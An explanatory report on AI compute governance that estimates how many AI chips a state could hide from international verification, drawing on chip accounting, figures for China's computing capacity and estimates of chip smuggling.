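# How much AI compute could a state hide from international verification?

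## What does it mean to hide AI compute?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some researchers have proposed that states agree to limit it, because they fear that very advanced models could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. States are unlikely to accept such limits if a rival can secretly ignore them, so an agreement would need verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". The verifier, meaning whoever does the checking, might be an international inspectorate or another state relying on its own satellites and spies.

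A verifier has to check both the compute a state has declared, meaning the chips and data centers it has reported, and any compute it has not. The second task depends heavily on how much compute a state could keep or gather without anyone finding out. Published figures range from about 10,000 high-end chips to more than a million. A state could repeat the computation that produced OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, in roughly six months with 10,000 such chips, or in theory in little more than a day with 1.5 million.

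### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, which mostly means multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000 according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post. At that price, phones and cheap laptops don't contain one. Ordinary chips can do the same calculations, but delays and limited memory make even hundreds of them a poor substitute for a single H100.

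Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips at once. A cluster is a set of chips connected to work on one task, and a data center is the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the steady power draw of 10,000 H100 chips at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. A cluster usually sits inside one data center, but in distributed training a developer trains one model on chips at several sites linked by ordinary networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has tried to write a legal definition of a cluster that covers distributed training. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more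 than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run, the computation that produces a model from data, by its total FLOP, and a chip by its FLOP per second. MIRI's definition equates 16 H100 chips with 15,840 trillion FLOP per second, or 990 trillion each.

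Chips differ a lot in speed, so a plain count is a poor measure of computing capacity. Estimates therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one H100. About three of Nvidia's older A100 chips make one H100e. The unit ignores memory, which limits how large a model the chips can train. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, fits 50 A100s under a ceiling of 16 H100e. Those 50 chips hold 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s, so they could train a larger model with about the same H100e. After this finding, MIRI added a memory ceiling to its definition.

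### Why agreements would rest on compute

Data, algorithms and skilled people matter to AI as well, but a verifier would struggle to count them. Anyone can carry an algorithm across a border on a memory stick. An AI chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, sell and plug in, and very few companies can make one. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in production. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. With inspectors at a modest number of plants, a verifier could count new chips as they are made and compare the total with the number it can locate. This is called chip accounting, and a shortfall would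 be a warning that chips may be hidden.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put most of the effort into tracking chips. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training would let many small sites act as one large one. A writer in War on the Rocks is a little more hopeful about finding the buildings, since data centers and their power sources are visible. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because a site that draws as much power as a city is easy to spot, so a state intent on cheating wouldn't build one.

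Nuclear arms control is the obvious model for verifying AI compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, take heavy investment to produce, come from a concentrated supply chain and can be counted. An important difference is that border detectors can pick up nuclear material, which is radioactive, but not chips. A count of chips therefore has to rely on factory records, sales records, inspections and information from people.

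A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires monitoring of it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds on training work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and better algorithms threaten the second because they get more capability out of each FLOP. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute adjusted for this improvement.

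### From chips to training runs

To say what a stock of chips is good for, one has to convert it into a training run:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

The third factor is needed because no cluster runs at its rated speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break. A share of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one H100 at 40% use delivers 990 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million, or about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year.

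The table applies this to four sizes that recur in the literature. MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount that might be combined with others in a distributed run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes a single data center above 100,000 H100e as "hard to hide". The largest size, 1.5 million, is one group's median estimate of what a covert Chinese project could acquire. The comparisons use Rahman's training totals of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5.

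| Chips (H100e) | FLOP in one year at 40% use | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | about 2 × 10²³ | 6% of DeepSeek-V3 |
| 5,000 | about 6 × 10²⁵ | roughly one GPT-5 |
| 100,000 | about 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 19 times GPT-5 |
| 1.5 million | about 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 280 times GPT-5 |

The formula can also be used to work out how many chips a given amount of compute requires. California's law SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could reach that total in a year with about 8,000 H100s, or in three months with about 32,000. A state could therefore use fewer chips if it trained for longer, provided that nobody found them during that time.

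These figures all assume the chips are in one well-connected cluster. Chips scattered over many sites would deliver less compute, sometimes much less. A state could also use hidden chips to run a finished model it had stolen, and for that purpose the count in H100e is a more useful measure than any training total.

### Where covert compute could come from

A state that wants to cheat has three ways to get compute for forbidden work. It can leave some chips out of its declaration when the agreement starts. It can obtain more chips later through smuggling or secret production. Or it can secretly use chips it has declared.

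Chips from the first two sources make up the hidden stock, which is all the AI chips a state holds but has not declared. Misusing declared chips does not add to that stock, but it can still contribute a nontrivial amount of compute to a covert training run. For example, a state that declared a million H100e and diverted 1% of their working time would gain the equivalent of 10,000 hidden H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their taxonomy on the different defence each source requires. The verifier guards against misuse by monitoring known chips, and in the worst case it can have the power to a whole facility cut. It guards against later acquisition by tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Chips kept back at the start are harder to deal with, because the verifier must find undeclared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task is the first to fail as the amount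 of compute needed for a violation shrinks. They also found that eight existing proposals for agreements, taken together, focus more on the misuse of declared chips than on either of the other two sources. They add that if no new chips can escape tracking, the verifier needs to search for hidden facilities only once, when a state joins.

No single method of detection covers all of this well. Hence the idea of layered verification, the use of several methods together so that what one misses another may catch. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and described six layers:

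- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- analog sensors, which record measurements such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

They count satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than any of the six layers. Their scheme covers large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so it isn't designed to detect a few dozen hidden chips. They also expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research on them is much further along. And a tap or sensor records nothing about a chip it isn't attached to. For now, then, detecting a hidden stock depends largely on the three layers that work through people, and on chip accounting.

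### What a complete estimate has to state

"How much could a state hide?" sounds like a request for one number. But detection is partly a matter of luck. One secret site comes to light within weeks because a technician talks, and another just like it lasts for years. The quantity worth estimating is therefore the largest hidden stock, or the largest covert training run, that has a stated chance of escaping detection for a stated time. For a chance *p* and a time *T*, it is the largest number of chips *N* for which

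P(no detection within *T*, given a hidden stock of *N*) ≥ *p*

A hypothetical example shows why both figures are needed. Suppose a hidden site with 100,000 H100e has a 5% risk of discovery each month. It then has a 90% chance of staying hidden for two months, a 54% chance for a year and a 29% chance for two years. A state that insists on a 90% chance can use the site for only two months, which yields about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. A state willing to accept a 29% chance may get two years of use and twelve times as much compute. An estimate of "100,000 chips" alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

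The literature has recognised both requirements for some time, though mostly qualitatively. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage and "reliable" means that detection is very likely.

Engineering can't settle how likely detection needs to be. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay from June 2026, applies a rule from cryptography in which the chance of detection, multiplied by the severity of the penalty, determines whether cheating is worthwhile. By this rule, a modest chance of detection can be enough if the penalty is severe. The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban suggest that governments may not decide by such a calculation. Washington and Moscow disagreed about the number of on-site inspections, and according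 to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept and did not come from a seismologist. The treaty that the parties signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that would have needed intrusive inspection.

### How researchers came to put numbers on it

Two works from 2023 started the discussion. One of them, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software on the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, which inspectors could later check against the developer's own records. Shavit's formula for the inspectors' workload already includes the two figures that a complete estimate needs, a detection probability and a time, which he sets to 0.9 and 30 days in a worked example. The scheme covers only chips that inspectors know about, so a training run small enough to fit on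 untracked chips would escape it. For this reason, Shavit also called for monitoring the chip supply chain.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violation. Earlier inspections under the nonproliferation regime were less effective. They concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting. This record is encouraging about what verification states will eventually accept, but less encouraging about the first version of any system, which is what an AI agreement would start with.

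For the next two years, research consisted mainly of catalogues of verification methods. Wasil and colleagues described ten, along with a way to evade each, and sorted them by the cooperation they need: a state can use some alone, others require access to the suspected country, and others depend on rules about chip design. A study by Scher and Thiergart followed in November 2024. In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) examined whether states could verify international AI agreements well enough to make them politically feasible. These studies explain how a verifier might catch a violation, but they mostly don't estimate how large a violation could go undetected.

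The first estimates, published in late 2025, were rules of thumb such as the 100,000 H100e of Scher and colleagues. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* put the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval expresses Epoch AI's uncertainty about how much was smuggled under export controls, not the chance of evading treaty inspectors. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that they could not rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but gave neither a probability nor a time. The figure of 1.5 million comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario for a deal between the United States and China the same month. It appears in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, with the warning that it is "before accounting for detection". It describes what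 a state might have when the agreement starts, and the chance of keeping that stock secret afterwards must be calculated separately.

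## How many existing chips could a state keep out of the first count?

When an agreement starts, each state declares the AI chips it holds, and a verifier has to judge whether the declaration is complete. Chip accounting gives the verifier an independent figure for comparison. The verifier starts with an estimate of everything the world's manufacturers have produced. It then subtracts the chips it can trace to an owner, and any others it has located at a known site:

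largest possible hidden stock = production − chips traced to an owner − other chips located at known sites

The result is only an upper bound on what states could be hiding. Most of the remainder probably sits in ordinary data centers that nobody has catalogued, such as those of small cloud companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply the method to data from the research group Epoch AI, which cover chips sold up to the end of 2025. Manufacturers had produced 20.2 million chips, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknowns. The large data centers that Epoch AI has catalogued from permits, company documents and satellite images hold about 15% of all the chips, or 3 million. Subtracting these from the 4.5 million probably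 changes little, because the largest data centers mostly belong to companies already on the list of owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The Chinese figure can't be a count of physical chips either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s alone. The difference matters to anyone searching for the hardware, because a million H100e could be 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 6.7 million H20s.

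Tracing a chip to its owner also helps only if the owner would tell the verifier where it is. Epoch AI's ownership data don't show which country the chips are in. A separate database, described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, but it doesn't show which buildings to inspect. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the United States were the state under suspicion and these companies helped their government hide chips, their purchase records would reveal little about where the chips had gone. The verifier could then count only chips that somebody had located, and the upper bound would rise from 4.5 million to about 17 million H100e.

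### From 4.5 million to "on the order of a million"

Koopmanschap and Barten write that much of the 4.5 million "can likely also be traced", which leaves "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They give no calculation for this smaller bound.

Reducing the remainder from 4.5 million to 1 million would require tracing 78% of it. Epoch AI traced the same share of the world total, but its task was much easier because seven companies seem to account for all of the 15.7 million it traced: the five American giants with about 14.3 million, Elon Musk's xAI with 0.55 million and the cloud company CoreWeave with 0.85 million. The remaining owners include dozens of small cloud companies, research laboratories and firms that run their own servers.

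Some of this is fairly easy to trace. Tesla, for instance, has disclosed 120,000 H100e. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects promoted by governments outside the United States, made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, mostly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's 7–8% share of Nvidia's data center revenue came to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of that year. By the same ratio, sovereign AI projects took about a million, and the governments behind them could presumably locate the chips.

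The 1.12 million H100e in China are harder to trace. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, and outsiders are unlikely to get a finer breakdown without China's help. If investigators trace 78% of the 3.36 million H100e elsewhere and none of those in China, about 1.9 million remain untraced, so the bound looks closer to two million than to one million.

The bound also covers hidden chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster could be that large only if one state owned every untraced chip and put them all in one place. A more natural ceiling for a single state is everything it possesses. For China, that is the 1.12 million H100e plus smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100e, for a total of about 1.8 million. China could hide all of them only by declaring that it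 had no chips, which nobody would believe.

### A bookkeeping error of a million

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can be larger than the remainder itself. Epoch AI corrected such an error on 15 April 2026, nine days after publishing its ownership data. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice by not subtracting them from the "Other" category. The correction removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total.

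That is as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire bound, and ten times the size of the 100,000 H100e data center that some researchers consider hard to hide. A verifier using the uncorrected data would have searched for chips that didn't exist, and an error in the other direction could have concealed a real stockpile. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the dataset without a version date, so a reader can't tell whether their 20.2 million figure includes the correction.

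Errors like this are hard to avoid with public data. For Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, Epoch AI infers the number sold largely from the company's revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners using Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, analysts' estimates, and the customers' own spending. Some of this requires judgment. Epoch AI raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that the fraction of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia had fallen during an AI boom. Those two percentage points equal roughly 130,000 H100e over three quarters.

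The production total is also incomplete, which makes the upper bound too low. It leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and every Chinese manufacturer except Huawei. ChinaTalk counts nine smaller Chinese manufacturers that have together sold about 200,000 H100e. An inspectorate could estimate the total much more accurately if manufacturers opened their shipping records, since it would no longer have to infer quantities from revenue. But a verifier with only public data can't treat a shortfall of a few hundred thousand H100e as evidence of cheating.

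### How much compute does China have?

For a single country the uncertainty is larger still. ChinaTalk's count adds up every route by which China gets compute and arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

- 460,000 in chips bought legally from foreign companies
- 452,000 in smuggled chips
- 904,000 in chips made by Chinese companies
- 1,026,000 in chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet

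A companion article estimated the total from the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude.

The last item on the list doesn't belong in a hidden stock, because those chips are in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, and the host governments could let inspectors in. Without them, ChinaTalk's count is about 1.8 million H100e inside China, which nearly matches Epoch AI's figure with smuggling added. This match is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and for Huawei from Epoch AI.

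Zhang Yunming, a Chinese vice minister of industry and information technology, said on 21 April 2026 that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion FLOP per second. The World Internet Conference (2026) adds that the figure refers to 16-bit operations. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion of these per second, so the official figure converts to 1.9 million H100e. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk use 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them, but this hardly changes the ratio to an H100, because most AI chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

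The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the announced 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 measures performance on more demanding arithmetic, which would reduce the figure to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS. China had also stopped submitting its most advanced machines as relations with the United States worsened. The gap is therefore weak evidence of hidden AI chips, though it does show how quickly a voluntary register can become useless.

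| Count of China's compute | Date | Million H100e | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | end of 2025 | 1.1 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought through official channels |
| Epoch AI plus its smuggling median | end of 2025 | 1.8 | the same, plus smuggled Nvidia chips |
| ChinaTalk, inside China | about end of 2025 | 1.8 | legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, including smaller makers |
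| ChinaTalk, total | about end of 2025 | 2.8 | the same, plus chips used remotely abroad |
| Chinese government | end of 2025 | 1.6 | "intelligent computing power" |
| Chinese government | end of March 2026 | 1.9 | the same |
| Chinese government | end of June 2026 | 2.2 | the same |

The government's figures for December and June come from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). They fit the outside estimates surprisingly well, but the reports don't list the chips counted, and it is unclear whether smuggled ones are included. Older official figures can't be used to check them, because the definition must have changed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS, and no plausible amount of buying could have multiplied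 that almost eighteenfold in a year.

The width of the range matters to a verifier because a state could under-declare within it. The low ends of ChinaTalk's intervals for chips inside China add up to about 1.1 million H100e, and the high ends add up to 3 million. If the true stock were 2.5 million and China declared 1.8 million, the declaration would match the best foreign estimates and still leave out 700,000. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also treat data on known Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they consider the coverage limited and the country's computing infrastructure generally opaque.

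Beijing itself is much better informed. By the spring of 2026, a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS), according to CGTN (2026). In September the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The monitoring records would be an obvious request for a negotiator to make. The published totals already limit what China could plausibly declare, since it would have to explain any figure well below them.

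### Why the first declaration is the weakest moment

Once an agreement is running, a verifier can track new chips from the factory and compare each inspection with the one before. At the first declaration, it has no earlier inspection, and most of the chips left the factory before anyone was tracking them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. A rough estimate can still help, because inspectors have grounds for an investigation if they expect more chips than the building could hold.

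*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes building the missing record from several years of sales data from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs mostly bought their chips through traceable channels, and they rate supply chain tracking as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100e. Their assessment seems optimistic for China. On ChinaTalk's figures, half the compute in China comes from Chinese manufacturers, and the state being verified controls their sales records. Another quarter is smuggled, and the foreign seller's records for those chips stop at the buyer who diverted them. Sellers outside China know which Chinese customer bought the chips only for the last quarter, which is imported legally.

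Chips missed in the first count would also stay usable for years, even at a hidden site without spare parts or support from the manufacturer. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an American supercomputing center had to replace only about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips per year. Chips at a hidden site would probably fail more often.

Scher and colleagues propose to register the largest clusters first. Their deadlines closely follow the time a cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which their agreement bans training:

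| Cluster (H100e) | Registration deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full rated speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | day 1 | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

At a more realistic 40% of rated speed, these periods would be 2.5 times as long. Most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so the schedule would bring the majority under monitoring quickly. The schedule works well when owners comply or when their own government is honestly trying to find them. If the government leaves a cluster out of the declaration, the cluster has no deadline and the verifier has to find it by other means.

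### What warning time and early records would change

Governments would probably negotiate for months or years before signing. During that time, a state that expects an agreement can move chips or stop publishing figures, and a rival can collect sales records and satellite images while nobody has much reason to falsify anything. Scher and colleagues want states to monitor clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centers on the first day so that nobody can remove chips.

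Whether delay helps the verifier depends on whether the verifier is already keeping records. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a 5% accounting error grows from 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 2.6 million a year later.

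The same growth makes early tracking very effective. If capacity multiplies by 2.6 every year, chips less than a year old make up about 62% of total capacity, and chips less than two years old make up 85%. A register of new chips started one year before an agreement would therefore cover well over half of the world's AI compute on the day of signing. Coverage would be lower in a country that relied on older chips or made its own without reporting them.

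Today's records fall short of such a register. Avellar and Grunewald examined what the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls. American export filings list cumulative shipments but don't show what is at a site now. Auditors could follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse logs, but sellers can forge documents, and many chips pass through a diffuse network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as low when used alone.

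Serial numbers are better evidence if inspectors check more than the label. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs. A chip that is switched on can provide stronger proof by identifying itself with a built-in cryptographic key.

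With a central register of serial numbers, a verifier wouldn't need to see every chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, inspectors who ask to see 59 chosen at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one missing chip. They would need to ask for 299 if only 1% were missing. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the stock, so a small team could check a stock of a million chips this way.

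The test has a gap when used for an arms agreement, because a state could fetch a requested chip from a secret site and deliver it on time. Export officials want to know whether a chip is still in the permitted country, while a treaty verifier wants to know whether it is in a monitored building. Inspectors would have to ask to see the chip at its registered address, or use a location check, in which trusted servers measure how long the chip takes to respond to a signal. A basic version already works on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The check doesn't work on chips in transit or in storage, and a capable adversary can manipulate the delays, but the verifier can at least ask about a registered chip that stops responding.

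All of this depends on who compiles the register. A register based on the state's declaration omits the hidden chips, so a random draw from it can never select them. If the register comes from the manufacturers, it includes the serial numbers of undeclared chips, and the state must account for them. Scher and Thiergart propose that firms keep such records by documenting every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. This record-keeping could begin without China's consent for Nvidia's chips, but for Huawei's it would require inspectors or trustworthy records at Chinese factories.

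## How many more chips could it smuggle or make in secret?

Even a perfect initial count of a state's chips would become outdated if the state smuggled in more or made them in secret. Smuggling is much better documented than secret manufacturing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and prosecutors, journalists and analysts have tracked many of the chips that got through.

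The most thorough estimate is still Epoch AI's, which has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, comparable to xAI's total. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

Chips smuggled into China are diverted from the legitimate supply chain abroad, then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI's researchers made one estimate of the total from the diversions and another from the sales, then combined the two.

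### Counting the chips that went missing

The first estimate is based on a database of diversion cases alleged in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Its 12 entries total about 157,000 chips, the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. Nearly 90% of that compute comes from two cases.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | American indictment over servers worth $2.5 billion |
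| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | press reports of chips missing from an audit |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | accusations against a Singapore cloud company |
| Nine others | 17,000 | 20,000 | court cases and interviews with dealers |

In the Super Micro case involving replica servers, prosecutors say the defendants sold the equipment to a front company in Southeast Asia. The indictment specifically identifies only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China, in April and May 2025, but according to prosecutors, the buyer couldn't have stored or used everything it ordered, and most of the servers went on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A seller or an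 export official could have compared those figures before the servers shipped.

According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a Taiwanese broker in the case pleaded guilty in November 2026, while a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. The indictment also describes a recording in which the broker and several other people switch the stickers that carry serial numbers, with the help of a hair dryer, shortly before Commerce Department officials were due to inspect the servers.

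The Megaspeed case is much weaker. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it located about 86,000 of them. The figure of 50,000 is the difference. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling and has announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

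Epoch AI allows for weak evidence of this kind. Its model assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. A further discount reflects the assumption that reports are about 80% accurate overall. The model then scales the remainder up to account for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

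The researchers set the median for the last term at 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. They expect smuggled chips to be detected more often than some other illicit goods, because catching a smuggler once can reveal years of earlier shipments. The resulting diversion estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

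In a later case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers, or 57%, entered China. That share is near the bottom of the range assumed for Super Micro, but one case this small is weak evidence of how much diverted hardware arrives.

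### Counting the chips on sale

The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise openly and reporters can call them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

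The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already turned such reports into an estimate by multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. Epoch AI's researchers adopted the method and added a correction for buyers who bypass the dealers:

smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

The 2024 estimate assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The logarithmic midpoints of those ranges are 75 vendors and about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. If vendors handle 82% of the trade, the median assumption, the total rises to about 146,000. But 75 vendors selling 12,000 chips each would sell 900,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how many large vendors there are, and reporters mostly met small ones.

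Fewer articles reported vendor counts for 2025, so the researchers widened their range to between 20 and 200 vendors. They also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in those months, and one seller accounted for about $400 million. The resale estimate for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

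Epoch AI combined the two estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the result. It averages each diversion result with a resale result, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging lets those values raise the combined median.

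Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either estimate, because a low average requires both draws to be low. This much narrowing is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both estimates use newspaper investigations, so their errors are probably related, and a fair interval would be somewhat wider than the published one.

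### What the detected share does to the total

The estimate of 530,000 H100e from diversion assumes that 25% of diverted chips are detected, which implies that the allegations total about 132,000 H100e after the discounts. Dividing 132,000 by a different detected share gives the estimate for that share. The last column assumes that every allegation is true and every missing chip reached China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total after discounts (H100e) | Total with allegations at face value (H100e) |
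| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 165,000 | 350,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of eight because one input ranges from 10% to 80%, and that input is based largely on an analogy with tax evasion and fraud. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that they can't confidently choose between 10% and 80% on the available evidence. They also give the range inconsistently, as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote.

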